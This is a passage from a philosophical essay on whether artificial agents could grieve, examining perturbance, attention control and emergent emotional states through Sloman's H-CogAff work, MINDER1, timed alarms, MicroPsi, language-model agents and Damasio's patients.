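The word "dismantling" is also too narrow for what many mourners do. Beaudoin discusses *Rabbit Hole*, a play about parents whose young son has been killed by a car. One parent wants to move house, and the other wants to stay. Beaudoin treats these as two strategies of reorganisation, one to remove reminders of the child and the other to preserve a connection with him. Martin might likewise stop reaching for the phone but go on asking himself what Clare would have thought. "Reorganisation" describes both strategies better than "dismantling", but it makes it harder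 to say when grief is over.

### One emotion or many?

Beaudoin concludes that grief is best understood as a prolonged process involving the whole system, not "a unitary emotion". In *Grief and the Unity of Emotion* (2017), the philosopher Matthew Ratcliffe agrees that grief is a process but argues that it is still one emotion, directed at a loss. He addresses only how people experience grief.

Grief is a difficult case because it contains so many other emotions. One of Ratcliffe's students felt angry with the chair her dead grandfather used to sit in. If we exclude this anger from her grief because people who aren't grieving get angry too, we will have to exclude sadness, hope and loneliness for the same reason, and probably nothing will be left. But not everything a mourner feels is part of grief. If someone pushes past the student on an escalator, her anger may have nothing to do with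 her grandfather.

Peter Goldie proposes that a mourner's narrative unifies the process of grief. Ratcliffe rejects this because some people grieve for years without being able to put their experience into any coherent story. He also notes that a narrative can connect unrelated events.

Ratcliffe argues that a person we love is also part of what makes our world make sense. After a death, a dinner table is no longer somewhere to sit down together, and a widow may find it strange that there is still a "home" where she can take her husband's belongings. He thinks the parts of grief belong together because they are all ways of recognising and responding to the same disturbance of that world.

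Both accounts treat the loss as affecting a wide network of habits and expectations, and both explain how a person can know about a death without having fully taken it in. The attachment structure also helps distinguish the two cases of anger. The student's anger at the chair comes from motives and expectations that concern her grandfather, and her anger at the stranger on the escalator does not. However, a stranger might make her angrier than usual because she is exhausted by grief, so a causal connection with the structure isn't quite enough, and the anger also has to concern the loss.

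Ratcliffe thinks the parts of grief are connected by more than cause and effect. He imagines someone who grieves for fifteen minutes after a death and then dies herself. It makes sense to say she had started to grieve. But if she lives, and after fifteen minutes the death never affects her again, although she hasn't repressed anything and still accepts that it happened, Ratcliffe finds the case incoherent. To start grieving is to start recognising a loss that changes one's whole world, and her world hasn't changed.

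A defender of the design-based account can explain most of this without calling the case incoherent. A large attachment structure takes a long time to reorganise, so if the disturbance stops after fifteen minutes, the structure was probably never there, unless something destroyed it. Ratcliffe allows for a brain injury, and an engineer could do the same to a robot by deleting the relevant parts of its software. The robot might then have grieved for fifteen minutes, but we would have to examine the deleted structure to find out.

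### What robot B would need

A computer that loses its connection to a server may try to reconnect every minute for a year. It has something like a goal that it can't achieve, and the attempts may slow down its other work. Hardly anyone would call this grief, because the computer has no record that the server has gone for good and doesn't evaluate the loss as bad. If robot B had no record that its partner was destroyed, its visits to the old spot would be a search. To grieve as Martin does, the robot would need to represent the loss as permanent and bad while still having motives that presuppose its partner exists.

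Robot B's partner would also have to matter to it as an individual. Ratcliffe points out that losing an accountant can badly disrupt someone's routines, but that grief involves care that goes beyond practical dependence. Beaudoin similarly describes love as a network of commitments to support, protect and understand the other. Robot B has goals of helping its partner, but its designers may have included them only because two robots deliver more than one does. The designers could check whether Robot B had helped its partner when no delivery depended on that help, or when helping delayed its own work.

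They could also give robot B a new partner of the same model. If it then works normally and its intrusive goals disappear, it was probably missing only the old partner's help with the work. If it works well with the new robot but keeps returning to whether it could have got the old one out of the fire, the case for calling its state grief is much stronger, even before anyone decides whether it feels sorrow.

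## What has been built and what it showed

A running program can support the argument about robot B by showing that a state like perturbance can occur in an agent with certain parts, or that some affective state helps an agent do its job. A program that only behaves in a way that looks emotional is much weaker evidence, since robot A does that too. Nobody has run the whole H-CogAff architecture. Sloman says in *The SimAgent Toolkit*, a guide to his group's software for building agents, that colleagues and students have implemented fragments of it but nothing as complex as the full design.

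### The nursery

In Beaudoin and Sloman's scenario, the nursemaid is a stationary machine outside the nursery. Robot nannies report problems to it, and it acts by sending them instructions. Its job is to keep as many babies well as possible. Other things being equal, it prefers older, faster and healthier babies.

Under the nursery's rules, solving one problem often causes another. Overcrowded babies start hitting one another, so keeping them all in one safe area doesn't work. A violent baby needs to be alone until it calms down. Injured babies recover in the infirmary, but only while a nanny is there, and they recover more slowly when more than three of them are there. Most nannies can carry only one baby, and carrying runs down their batteries faster. When a nanny's battery is nearly flat, it takes two ordinary nannies or one strong one to carry it to the recharge point. A dead baby makes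 the others nearby more likely to fall ill.

Suppose twenty babies each develop a problem every fifteen minutes, and the nursemaid needs a minute to deal with each problem. She faces eighty problems an hour and has time for sixty. She would leave twenty unsolved however well she ordered her work, and deciding which ones to leave also takes time. A faster nursemaid would leave fewer, but Beaudoin and Sloman point out that technology can reduce such limits without removing them.

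They say the domain includes several independent sources of motivation. This seems slightly overstated, because nearly all the nursemaid's goals serve the babies' welfare. Her motives compete mainly for time and nannies. Martin's motives also conflict because of his values. For example, he wants his pain to stop but thinks that wanting this is disloyal to Clare.

### NML1 and MINDER1

Beaudoin's design for the nursemaid became known as NML1. One requirement bears directly on grief. If a baby dies while the nursemaid is on the way to rescue it, she should drop the rescue, find the actions that served only that goal, and reassess any other goals that depended on it. Beaudoin and Sloman suggest she might need an index linking her actions to her motives.

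After the fire, robot B could have used such an index to find every goal and plan that presupposed the partner and delete them all in a few seconds. But this fix is harder than an engineer might expect. A complete index would take a lot of work to maintain in an agent with years of experience, and a habit such as glancing at the partner's usual spot may never have been an explicit goal that the index could include. Beaudoin and Sloman also noted that goals an agent has rejected often come back for consideration.

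Beaudoin's 1994 thesis presented NML1 as a broad design based on an existing architecture, the Procedural Reasoning System, and proposed perturbance as a subject for further study. NML1 shows that a designer can specify the parts by what they do for the babies. But a specification is weak evidence about emergent states, because it is hard to tell from a description of the parts how they will interact.

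In *MINDER1*, Wright and Sloman (1997) described a working agent with limited resources in a complex, changing simulated world. It implemented part of the group's architecture for processing motives and controlling attention. They reported that perturbance, which they described as a "global processing state", meaning that it belongs to the agent as a whole, could emerge from interactions between the agent's components.

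This is the most direct evidence that an agent like robot B is possible. It counters the view that losing control of attention requires an emotion module or a human brain. But the claim that this loss of control can emerge doesn't establish how often it does, or whether the agent would do better without it.

In the nursery, it would also be easy to confuse perturbance with overload. With eighty problems an hour, a record of the nursemaid's attention would show constant interruptions even if she dealt with each problem once and never thought about it again. To tell the two apart, a researcher could remove most of the babies, so that the nursemaid had plenty of time, and then have her postpone a motive concerning one of those left. She would be in a state of perturbance if the motive kept interrupting her planning despite her efforts to set it aside. Otherwise, the earlier interruptions could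 be put down to overload.

Wright and Sloman called MINDER1 "protoemotional" and said perturbant states are characteristic of many states people call emotional. The prefix seems right, since losing control of attention is only part of what robot B would need in order to grieve.

### Timed alarms

In the mid-1990s, Timothy Norman and Long, two computer scientists in London, worked on the same problem of limited attention, but their aim was to save planning time. *Alarms* proposed a mechanism for agents that set their own goals and might have far more than they could think about. (Timothy Norman is not the Norman who co-wrote the three-level theory of affect.) The alarms in this paper are more like alarm clocks than like the alarm system in CogAff, so "timed alarm" is a clearer name.

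A timed alarm links a goal to an intensity that changes over time. For example, a warehouse agent may have to prepare a customer's order of frozen food by 17:00. The work takes two hours, and starting before 11:00 would let the food spoil. The intensity rises linearly from 11:00 to 15:00, the latest the agent can start and still finish on time. The peak intensity depends on the goal's importance.

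The agent considers a goal only when its intensity reaches a threshold, which is the same for all goals and rises as the agent gets busier. If the intensity goes from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.5, the agent considers the order at 13:00. If it is busy and the threshold is 0.9, it does so at 14:36. If the threshold is above 1, it never considers the order unless something else raises the intensity. An opportunity or a danger can raise it temporarily.

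Norman and Long work through a case where a customer arrives early, at time 20 on an arbitrary scale. The danger of failing the customer pushes the order over the threshold, and the threshold then rises because the agent is busy. A goal to restock the warehouse reaches full intensity around time 35, but the agent doesn't consider it until time 50, well after it has finished the order and the threshold has started to fall.

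The mechanism was implemented and tested on a simulated warehouse agent, but no figures were given comparing this agent with one that lacked the mechanism. The example shows that the mechanism can postpone a less urgent goal as intended, but it does not show how much thinking this saves.

*Motivation-based direction of planning attention in agents with goal autonomy* (Norman, 1997) followed a simulated agent from 6 a.m. on a Monday until 5 a.m. the next day. The threshold that goals must pass to get the agent's attention appears to start at 5, rise to 7.5 at 11 a.m., and fall to 2.5 by 4 a.m. When the threshold is lower, the agent can consider goals it would have ignored during the day. Beaudoin gave a similar explanation of why intrusive thoughts are so common in bed, but Norman's threshold falls at night because an agent with little to do is free to consider minor goals.

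This agent would usually stay in control of its attention. Once it has decided to act on a goal, the goal's intensity drops for a while, and the agent can delete unwanted goals. But Norman and Long use an automatic process to check for missing recurring goals and recreate them without any reasoning. If the agent has to restock something every Thursday, for example, deciding this afresh each week would be wasteful.

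Suppose the designers had given such an agent a permanent goal of checking its partner's battery at nine each morning. After the fire, the agent judges the goal pointless and deletes it, but the automatic process finds it missing and puts it back. This closely resembles Martin picking up the phone at seven, and it results from a feature meant to save the agent from thinking. It would become perturbance if the goal were also intense enough to keep disrupting other plans and the agent couldn't lower that intensity.

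The designers could prevent this. Norman and Long allow recurring goals that exist only while a condition holds, such as a customer remaining reliable, and a small monitoring program reports when the condition no longer holds. The designers would need to make the battery check, and every other habit that involved the partner, conditional on the partner's existence. In a large agent, they would probably miss some.

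### Hunger in a crowd

In *Affect and Agent Control*, Scheutz and Sloman (2001) tested whether a much simpler affective state was useful. Their agents moved around a flat simulated world, looking for food that appeared in random places and later disappeared. They died if they ran out of energy or touched another agent or a lethal object. Once they were old enough, they could produce offspring, which used energy.

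An agent chose its direction by computing *aS* + *bF*. *S* combined the directions and distances of nearby objects detected by sonar, *F* did the same for food, and *a* and *b* weighted the two. In the reactive agents, *b* was fixed, so food always attracted them. In the affective agents, an extra component called "hunger" changed *b* according to their energy level. They went for food when they were low on energy and otherwise tended to avoid it.

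Scheutz and Sloman first put five agents of one kind into the world, then five of each kind together. The table gives the number of agents alive after 10,000 updates, averaged over ten runs, for four of their seven environments.

| Lethal objects | Reactive, alone | Affective, alone | Reactive, mixed | Affective, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| 10 still, 10 moving | 11.9 | 17.2 | 1.6 | 14.5 |
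| 30 still, 30 moving | 7.5 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 15.1 |
| 50 still, 50 moving | 0.2 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

The affective agents did better in every environment, and in mixed groups they almost always drove the reactive agents to extinction. The one notable exception is in the second row, where an average of 1.6 reactive agents survived. Given the spread that Scheutz and Sloman report, sixteen reactive agents must have survived in one run and none in the other nine.

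Hunger mostly benefited the descendants of the affective agents. When Scheutz and Sloman removed reproduction and compared survivors or average lifespans, the reactive agents almost always did slightly better. Scheutz and Sloman explain that affective agents spread out more because they aren't always heading for the same food as everyone else, so their offspring are born into less crowded places.

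The result changed when agents also needed water, and the affective agents won even without reproduction. Always going for the nearest resource is a poor strategy for an agent with two needs. The result fits Simon's idea that an agent with several motives needs ways of controlling them.

Scheutz and Sloman also let the effect of the energy sensor evolve from a random starting value. Each offspring had a one-in-three chance of a small change in the strength of the link between energy and attraction to food. With no lethal objects, the link evolved to work like hunger in five runs out of ten. With thirty lethal objects of each type, it did so in only two runs. In the two most dangerous environments, the affective agents died out. In another experiment, they started with reactive agents whose offspring sometimes had the extra component. No reactive agent survived to the end of any run.

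Scheutz and Sloman say that the state "deserves its name" because the agents evolved to become more interested in food as their energy ran out. This is a better defence than most programmers can give for their labels, because the link could have evolved the other way round, and "hunger" would then have been the wrong word.

Scheutz (2000), in *Surviving in a Hostile Multi-Agent Environment*, had already argued that simple states interpretable as "hunger" and "mood" are useful. These experiments show that such states can be worth having in certain worlds, which MINDER1 did not show for perturbance. But the states involve no loss of control, since the agents have no deliberation to disrupt. Scheutz and Sloman also found that agents with some ability to deliberate did less well than the affective agents in a surprising variety of environments. They suggest that this might help explain why so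 few species evolved a deliberative layer. If so, the conditions that make perturbance possible may be rare in nature, even if perturbance is common in the agents that meet them.

### Emergent or built in?

A sceptic can say that the perturbance in a program like MINDER1 is no more emergent than robot A's sadness, because somebody wrote the motive generators, chose the threshold and decided how insistence works. In SimAgent, a set of rules runs for a given number of cycles and then stops to let others run, so a programmer can set even the limit on an agent's thinking time. If a motive at 0.8 gets past a threshold of 0.6, the program is only executing the rules it was given.

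All of this is true of any program, so it can't by itself show that a state was built in. If a heating system's thermostat is far from the radiator, the room keeps getting too hot and then too cold because the heat takes time to reach the sensor. The fitter chose the temperature and the thermostat's position, and a good engineer could have predicted the swings from the plans, but no part of the system has the job of making the temperature swing. A state can therefore be emergent even if every setting was deliberate and nobody is surprised by the result. An attention filter's failure to keep motives out can be emergent in the same way, because no part of the agent has the job of making the filter fail.

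The sceptic's stronger argument is that someone looking for perturbance could adjust a model's settings until it appeared. Wright and Sloman were interested in perturbance, so it matters how they chose their settings. If a programmer simply fixed one motive's insistence at 0.8 and made sure that nothing could lower it, the demonstration would be little better than a shallow model without the label "sad".

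One way to answer this is to choose the settings by a criterion unrelated to emotion, such as how many babies survive. Suppose a researcher runs the nursery with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and finds that most babies survive at 0.5. If perturbance occurs at every threshold up to 0.7, it is a side effect of the best available design. If it occurs only below 0.3, where the nursemaid is too distracted to save anyone, a competent designer would avoid it without trying to. Scheutz and Sloman's evolving agents passed a similar test for hunger. A researcher could test perturbance the same way by letting the threshold and the rules for insistence evolve, with the number of surviving babies as the only measure of success.

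Removing parts during a run would also help. If perturbance depends on the interaction of motive generators, the filter and meta-management, then either disabling the generators or restoring meta-management's control over insistence should end it. A program might also contain a monitor that reports perturbance, much as ACRES had a monitor that named its emotions. Deleting the monitor should not affect the perturbance. If the perturbance disappears too, the programmer has probably built an emotion module under another name.

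### Simulated infants

The other implemented part of H-CogAff concerns attachment. In the collection edited by Wyatt and colleagues, Petters lists his 2006 work and Wright's as implementations of subsets of the architecture. Petters simulated infants that must balance exploring their surroundings against staying close to a carer. He drew on the attachment theory of John Bowlby and Mary Ainsworth. In her best-known experiment, Ainsworth observed how infants behave when their carer leaves the room and comes back.

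An infant has good reasons to have both motives, since it learns little if it never explores and may be in danger if it never checks where its carer is. The competition between them therefore passes the test of whether a designer would want the parts anyway. A simulation that matches the behaviour of real infants is still only moderate evidence about what goes on in a child, because other designs could match that behaviour too.

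In the same collection, Petters explains how an attachment structure might form in the full architecture. Motives concerning a particular person compete with others, and the useful ones gradually gain influence. The effects of an important motive then spread through the agent as it produces new plans, preferences, automatic responses and generators of further motives. Petters follows the 1996 paper on grief and calls this spread "diffusion". Robot B is supposed to have gone through this process in its years with its partner.

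Petters's account of grief is still a verbal explanation. To demonstrate it, a researcher would have to let an agent build up an attachment through diffusion, remove the other individual, and see whether the agent lost control of its attention. The researcher should not write the attachment in by hand, because they would then be choosing how much of the agent the loss would disturb.

### MicroPsi

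Joscha Bach's MicroPsi also has no emotion module, but it is based on the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner's Psi theory rather than on attention filters. A MicroPsi agent has a few needs. Some are bodily, such as energy and avoiding damage, some are cognitive, such as reducing uncertainty and being competent, and one is a social need for signs of acceptance from others. When the agent's supply of something it needs falls below a target level, an urge arises, and the urges compete to determine what the agent does next.

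A few general settings influence how the agent perceives, plans and acts. Arousal is its readiness to act. Resolution is how much detail it considers, so an agent with low resolution thinks quickly but may miss things. The selection threshold is how much stronger another motive must be to replace the current one, which stops the agent from constantly switching between two needs of similar strength.

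In MicroPsi, an emotion is a pattern of motivation and settings such as arousal, resolution and selection threshold. An agent that has to cross unfamiliar ground and has often failed at similar tasks might have high arousal and low resolution, and repeatedly stop to check its surroundings. An observer could reasonably call this anxiety. Anger might involve similar arousal and resolution, but with a motive to remove an obstacle and a high selection threshold that keeps the agent pursuing that motive.

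This design does well on the test of depth, because a designer with no interest in emotion would still want an agent to think in less detail when it is short of time, or to finish one job before starting another. The design also explains moods more naturally than perturbance does, because a general setting needn't be about anything. A gloomy agent, for example, could plan cautiously whatever it was doing.

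Grief is harder to explain with MicroPsi. Martin and a man who has lost his job might have the same arousal and resolution, so the difference between them has to come from their motives and memories. MicroPsi includes both, but a pattern of settings doesn't explain why thoughts of Clare keep returning after Martin has put them aside. The selection threshold works automatically, so it doesn't provide the meta-management that Sloman thinks perturbance requires.

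*Group cohesion in multi-agent scenarios as an emergent behavior* (2022) applies Psi theory to a simulated society of agents driven by needs. It criticises mainstream cognitive architectures for dividing the mind into specialised modules and treating emotion as one more to add later, a criticism Sloman would share. But the emergent behaviour in the title is a behaviour of groups, and agents could form close groups because each needs acceptance, without any of them being in an emergent emotional state.

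Some recent designers have simplified further, using only valence (how good or bad things are for the agent), arousal and drive as control variables, with no list of emotions. Whether such a model is shallow depends on what the variables do. Valence has an ordinary use if it summarises how well the agent's needs are being met and guides its choice of actions. If it only selects a facial expression, the model is as shallow as robot A.

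### Agents built around language models

Many current agents are programs built around a language model. The program records the agent's tasks and what has happened so far, and includes part of this record in the text it gives the model at each step. A programmer can easily add an emotion component by storing a number for sadness and inserting a sentence such as "You are feeling very sad" into this text whenever the number is high.

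Such an agent would react oddly to McDermott's renaming test. Robot A behaves the same whatever its variable is called, but if the programmer tells a language model "Your G0034 is very high", most of the effect will probably disappear. The word matters because the model has learned from a huge amount of text how sad people talk and act. Its behaviour can be subtle and varied, with hesitations and changes of subject that nobody wrote rules for.

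This agent is hard to classify under Sloman's definition because the relationship between its inputs and outputs is complex, but the complexity is in the language model. The emotion component is only a number and a sentence, and a designer with no interest in emotion would leave both out, so the component is shallow. Convincing behaviour is mainly evidence that the model is good at producing what people expect from someone sad, not that anything in the agent is competing for attention.

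The case would be more interesting if the agent had competing tasks. Suppose a language-model agent runs the warehouse, and another part of the program adds an alert to the agent's input whenever a robot fails to answer a routine check. After the fire, the destroyed partner fails every check. The agent writes itself a note to ignore these alerts until it has planned the day's deliveries, but they keep arriving. They take up more and more of the limited text the model can use at each step, and the plans get worse.

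Every part of this agent has an ordinary use, and none is there to produce sadness. The agent also tries to control what it attends to and fails. In H-CogAff, the generators that produce insistent motives are as much a part of the agent as its planner. Treating the warehouse agent's alerts as external and counting only the language model as the agent would be like counting only a person's deliberation as the person. If the alert system is part of the agent in the same way as H-CogAff's generators, and its alerts set goals instead of just reporting facts, then the agent is in a simple state of perturbance, unless it can turn the alerts off and merely hasn't done so.

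## Whether such states arise without an emotion module

The warehouse agent with its unanswered alerts is only one design, and its programmer could have made the alerts easier to turn off. Sloman and Croucher argued more generally in 1981 that an agent suited to the conditions an intelligent agent has to cope with will be liable to emotional states, even without an emotion module.

### The argument in steps

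Ten years later, Beaudoin and Sloman listed the features of motive processing that the argument relies on. With details from their list, it goes roughly like this:

1. The agent has many motives, which don't all derive from one top-level goal.
2. The agent can only partly predict its changing world, and some events happen too fast for it to think them through.
3. It can deliberate about only a few things at once.
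4. So it needs some way for a new motive to interrupt its deliberation.
5. Whatever decides which motives may interrupt has to work quickly, so it uses rules that are sometimes wrong.
6. So a motive may take over the agent's deliberation when it shouldn't, and the agent may be unable to stop it.

*A General Theory of Intelligence* supports part of the first premise. It holds that, except in trivial situations, an intelligent system with too little knowledge and too few resources always has several goals at once. Such a system never fully achieves a goal and may have to pursue it again when its surroundings change.

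But several goals can serve a single purpose. A robot whose only purpose is to deliver parcels has to charge its battery, avoid people and check its load. Beaudoin and Sloman grant that the subgoals of one goal cause some of the same complications, especially when something unexpected happens. The later steps therefore seem to need competing goals, whether or not those goals are independent.

Independence makes the competition between goals harder to settle. Beaudoin and Sloman argue that people have no common scale for comparing their health with their friendships, because with one, anyone who preferred A to B and B to C would also prefer A to C, and people's preferences don't always follow that pattern. A robot's designer could supply a common scale, but the robot would still need time to work out where each goal belonged on it.

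The second premise is true of a nursery but not of every environment. A program that proves theorems can finish each task before looking at anything new, because the next theorem can wait. This is a problem for an example Sloman gave in 1990, an almost bodiless intelligence that is sorrowful when a mathematical discovery falls through. Such a mind may be possible, but if it did only mathematics, hardly anything in its world would be urgent, and the argument would give no reason to expect it to have an interrupt.

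The third premise is plainly true of people. For a computer, it depends partly on how much hardware the owner will pay for.

One way to avoid the fourth step is to do without deliberation. Philip Agre and David Chapman's program Pengi played an arcade game in which the player fights and dodges bees among movable blocks. Events in the game happened too quickly for planning, so Pengi responded to each situation by proposing several actions and selecting one, with no deliberation to interrupt. Beaudoin and Sloman reply that people often have to think before they can solve a problem, even in a fast-changing environment. An agent that deliberates could check for new motives once a second instead of letting them interrupt it. But if it can then drop its plan to act on a new motive, it still has an interrupt, with a delay of up to a second.

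In defence of the fifth step, a goal's importance often depends on facts that take time to work out. Beaudoin and Sloman point out that a step towards a very important goal may matter little if there is another way to get there. For example, reaching charger 1 isn't worth an interruption if charger 2 is free. Urgency also doesn't always rise steadily. The right time for planting seeds, for instance, comes round every year. A fast rule can be reliable for simple facts, such as whether a robot's battery is below 10%. But a fast rule for judging importance or urgency has to ignore most of the relevant facts, so it will often be wrong.

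Only part of the last step follows. Fallible rules will sometimes let in a motive they should have kept out, but that doesn't mean the agent can't keep it out afterwards. An engineer could let deliberation overrule the fast rules, so that any motive the agent had considered and rejected stayed out for good. The agent would still have many pointless interruptions, but never the same one twice, and it would never be in a state of perturbance.

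The argument therefore also needs the premise that the agent has only limited control over its own fast rules. Designers have a good reason to limit that control. Suppose the nursemaid decides that baby 7's low-battery signals are a nuisance and shuts them out. Even if the signals are false today, the battery may really run down tomorrow, and then nothing will warn the nursemaid. But this is a reason to make overruling the rules temporary or difficult, not impossible. How prone an agent is to perturbance will depend on how much control its designers give it.

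### Possible, inevitable, useful or necessary

It is easy to confuse four claims about states like robot B's:

- They are possible: an agent with these mechanisms can get into one.
- They are inevitable: every such agent will get into one sooner or later.
- They are useful: an agent does better because it gets into them.
- They are necessary for intelligence: an agent that could never be in one could not be intelligent.

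Moffat and colleagues list Sloman and Croucher, along with Frijda and Oatley, among theorists who think a machine with needs and limited power and knowledge would "have to be emotional in order to survive". In 2004 Sloman complained that many readers had misread his 1981 paper with Croucher as making a similar claim, that emotions are necessary. He said they had argued that the mechanisms a resource-limited robot needs for intelligence in a fast-changing environment "would inevitably produce the *possibility* of emotional states".

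A mechanism can be necessary even if its side effects are not. A city needs roads, for example, and roads make traffic jams possible, but the city doesn't need the jams. Sloman added that disruptive emotions can get in the way of sensible decisions, so the argument doesn't show that they are useful either.

The argument doesn't quite show that such states are inevitable. In Sloman's sentence, the mechanisms inevitably make them possible, just as every wine glass can break although some never do. Readers have some reason to expect a stronger claim, since the 1981 paper is titled *Why robots will have emotions*, and Beaudoin and colleagues summarise it as claiming that future robots "will exhibit" humanlike emotional thinking as a necessary by-product. In their own argument, Beaudoin and colleagues conclude that certain agents will necessarily be "subject to" perturbance, which may mean only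 that these agents are liable to it.

Whether an agent that is liable to perturbance ever has an episode depends on how likely one is in any given month and on how long the agent runs. Suppose the chance of an episode is 1% each month. Over ten years, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70%. If the agent learns to manage its attention, so that the monthly chance halves every year, the ten-year figure falls to about 21%. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for any agent.

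The claim that such states are possible is much easier to establish. Sloman notes that a single example proves that something can occur, although it may be hard to check that the example has been described correctly. MINDER1 would be such an example if the claim that it showed perturbance were correct. But one program can't show that every agent of a certain kind is liable to the state. Sloman needs the general argument for that, including the extra premise about limited control.

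### Thrashing

Ordinary computers get into states that no programmer intended. An operating system runs many programs by giving each a short turn. When memory is scarce, it moves some programs' data to disk and brings the data back when they need it. If there are too many programs, each turn begins with a wait for data that earlier turns pushed out. The computer then spends most of its time switching between programs and little time running them, which engineers call thrashing.

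A computer can thrash without having a thrashing module. Thrashing arises from the mechanisms for sharing time and memory, which the computer needs to run so many programs. Thrashing itself has no use, so it illustrates how a state can arise from necessary mechanisms without being necessary.

Scheutz makes a similar comparison to a computer that locks up. Two programs may each hold a device the other is waiting for, such as a printer and a scanner, so neither can continue. He suggests that guilt and infatuation may likewise result from interactions between an agent's parts. If so, he says, there will never be a robot like Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek* who has humanlike or better intellectual abilities but cannot have the emotions connected with them.

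Engineers can prevent that sort of lock-up by making every program request devices in the same order, and they can reduce thrashing by adding memory or running fewer programs at once. The conclusion therefore needs care, because a robot like Data could exist if someone found an equally effective remedy for perturbance.

An agent's deliberation can become overloaded in much the same way. Suppose four new motives get through its filter every minute, and it takes 12 seconds to consider each one. That leaves 12 seconds of each minute for planning. If the agent can consider each motive in 6 seconds, it has 36 seconds left, so handling motives twice as fast gives it three times as long to plan. A fifth motive each minute would take all of the slower agent's planning time but still leave the faster one 30 seconds.

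The remaining time is also split into short periods. If the four motives arrive at regular intervals, the slower agent plans for 3 seconds at a time and the faster one for 9. If an agent needs 4 seconds after every interruption to find its place in the plan, the slower agent makes no progress, although it seems to have a fifth of every minute free.

Thrashing is a weaker model of grief because it normally ends when the load falls, whereas robot B might have only one delivery to make all day and still be unable to keep its planning focused on it.

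### Whether better engineering would remove the state

Faster hardware would relieve an overloaded agent if nothing else changed, but owners often give a faster machine more work. With twice as many babies, the nursemaid might receive eight motives a minute and take 6 seconds over each, which again uses 48 seconds of every minute.

Faster hardware may not help at all when the interruptions come from inside the agent. Suppose one of robot B's habits produces a motive to check on its partner, and the motive returns a fixed number of processing steps after the robot rejects it. On hardware that is twice as fast, the robot rejects the motive in half the time, but the motive also returns twice as often, so the robot loses the same share of every minute. Faster hardware would help if the motive came only when the robot passed its partner's empty bay, because the warehouse layout and the robot's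 route would then limit how often that happened.

Better filters could keep out many useless motives, but even an excellent filter should let through a lot of false alarms. Suppose considering a motive takes a minute, while ignoring a real emergency does as much harm as losing 1,000 minutes. The filter should then admit any motive with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an emergency. About 999 in every 1,000 motives just above that limit will waste the agent's time, even though the filter is working as well as it can with the information it has.

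This explains why a well-designed robot would have unwanted interruptions, but not why the same one would keep recurring. Once robot B has recorded that its partner is destroyed, there is no chance that the partner needs help. A filter could block the motive if the designers made sure that each new conclusion updated every rule it affected, but with 100 conclusions and 1,000 rules, they would have to consider 100,000 pairs.

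Separate processors may be the most effective remedy. If one processor planned robot B's deliveries and another considered new motives, thoughts of its partner could not slow its route planning. However, Beaudoin and Sloman distinguish limits on what an agent can think about from limits on what it can do. Robot B has only one set of wheels, so if one processor selects the loading dock as the destination and the other selects the old spot, something has to choose between them. An insistent motive could keep forcing that choice, though it would interrupt less often than a motive that disrupted every stage of planning.

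All these measures would make loss of control rarer, and in a simple agent they might eliminate it. They probably wouldn't eliminate it in a complicated agent unless they also gave the agent reliable control over the rules for what may interrupt it.

### Damasio's patients

Damasio inferred from patients with frontal lobe damage that intelligence requires emotion, a claim that Sloman denies. Campbell (1999), in a review of Damasio's book *Descartes' Error*, explains that the "error" is to regard emotion as separate from intellectual activity.

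One of these patients drove to the laboratory on icy roads. When a driver in front of him panicked and skidded, he stayed calm and crossed the ice safely. The next day, Damasio offered him two dates for his next appointment. The patient spent most of half an hour listing reasons for and against each date. When Damasio picked one, he accepted it at once.

Patients with frontal damage often did well on intelligence tests even though they could no longer run their lives. Some argue that because such damage impairs both intelligence and emotion, intelligence must require emotion. Sloman calls this reasoning obviously flawed, since both could depend on some common mechanism.

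Sloman (1998), in *Damasio, Descartes, Alarms and Meta-management*, had already discussed Damasio's theories alongside a design with reactive, deliberative and meta-management mechanisms and global alarms. In this design, the common mechanism might be meta-management. A patient with damaged meta-management might fail to notice that he had spent long enough comparing dates. He would also be less capable of humiliation or infatuation, if these involve losing a kind of control that he no longer has.

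Sloman is right that the inference fails if the joint loss is the only evidence. But Damasio also proposed a mechanism, in which experience links options with bodily signals that he called "somatic markers", and bad options trigger unpleasant ones. These signals eliminate most of the options before the person starts to reason. Comparing ten options in pairs takes 45 comparisons, but if markers eliminate eight, only one comparison is left.

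Damasio supported his theory with a gambling experiment. Players chose cards from four decks, two of which paid larger prizes but lost players money in the long run. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before choosing from a bad deck, and they learned to avoid those decks. Patients with frontal damage did neither. This is better evidence than a general decline in both emotion and judgement, because the theory predicts which signal the patients should lack and what that signal should do. A common cause could still explain both the missing sweat and the bad choices, but the case for Damasio's theory is reasonable.

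Sloman could accept the defence's claim that people choose badly without quick, learned evaluations of their options, since his own fast rules for insistence also rely on rough judgements to save deliberation. He and Damasio would then disagree partly about which part of the process to call emotional. Sloman argues that if "emotion" covers all goals and preferences, intelligence trivially requires emotion, because nobody acts without motivation, a point he credits to David Hume. If the word covers only states in which one part of the mind disrupts another, he thinks intelligence does not require it.

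There is an interesting claim between these two. Someone might have preferences but no quick way to use them to narrow the choices, which is how Damasio would explain the half-hour spent on two dates. That would be a discovery about people, not a truism. But it doesn't extend to every intelligent agent, because a robot that couldn't decide between two dates could stop after ten seconds and choose at random.

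In *Affective Computing*, Picard extended the neurological findings to machines, suggesting that computers with emotions might make better decisions. The evidence from patients makes this worth trying, but those patients had lost something that the rest of their brain relied on. A computer without emotions may have other ways of doing what emotions do in people.

SelfAwarePatterns' *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019) reports that Damasio and Kingston Man later proposed an "artificial equivalent of feeling" for machines, which would depend on homeostasis, the way living things keep their internal conditions within a narrow range. The designers would be adding feelings on purpose, so a successful machine would not show that emotions arise unplanned. But a robot that had to look after its own condition would have motives that didn't come from its job. It would fit the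 first premise of the 1981 argument better than an ordinary warehouse robot does, and might be more liable to perturbance as a result.

### Emotions as mechanisms with a purpose

Other theorists think emotional states are themselves useful. According to Beaudoin and Sloman, Keith Oatley and Philip Johnson-Laird hold that the mind consists of modules that need some way to coordinate. When a person's plan suddenly looks much more or less likely to succeed, a signal locks the modules into one of about five modes, such as happiness, anxiety or anger. Each mode tends to suppress the others and favours certain kinds of action. If the weather turns while the mountain guide is leading her group to a summit, anxiety helps her by making her stop thinking about the summit and look for a way down.

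Nico Frijda, whose theory ACRES implemented, holds that the mind always unconsciously checks whether events affect its concerns. When they do, the mind may produce a tendency to act. On both theories, emotion helps an agent select from more possibilities than it can consider.

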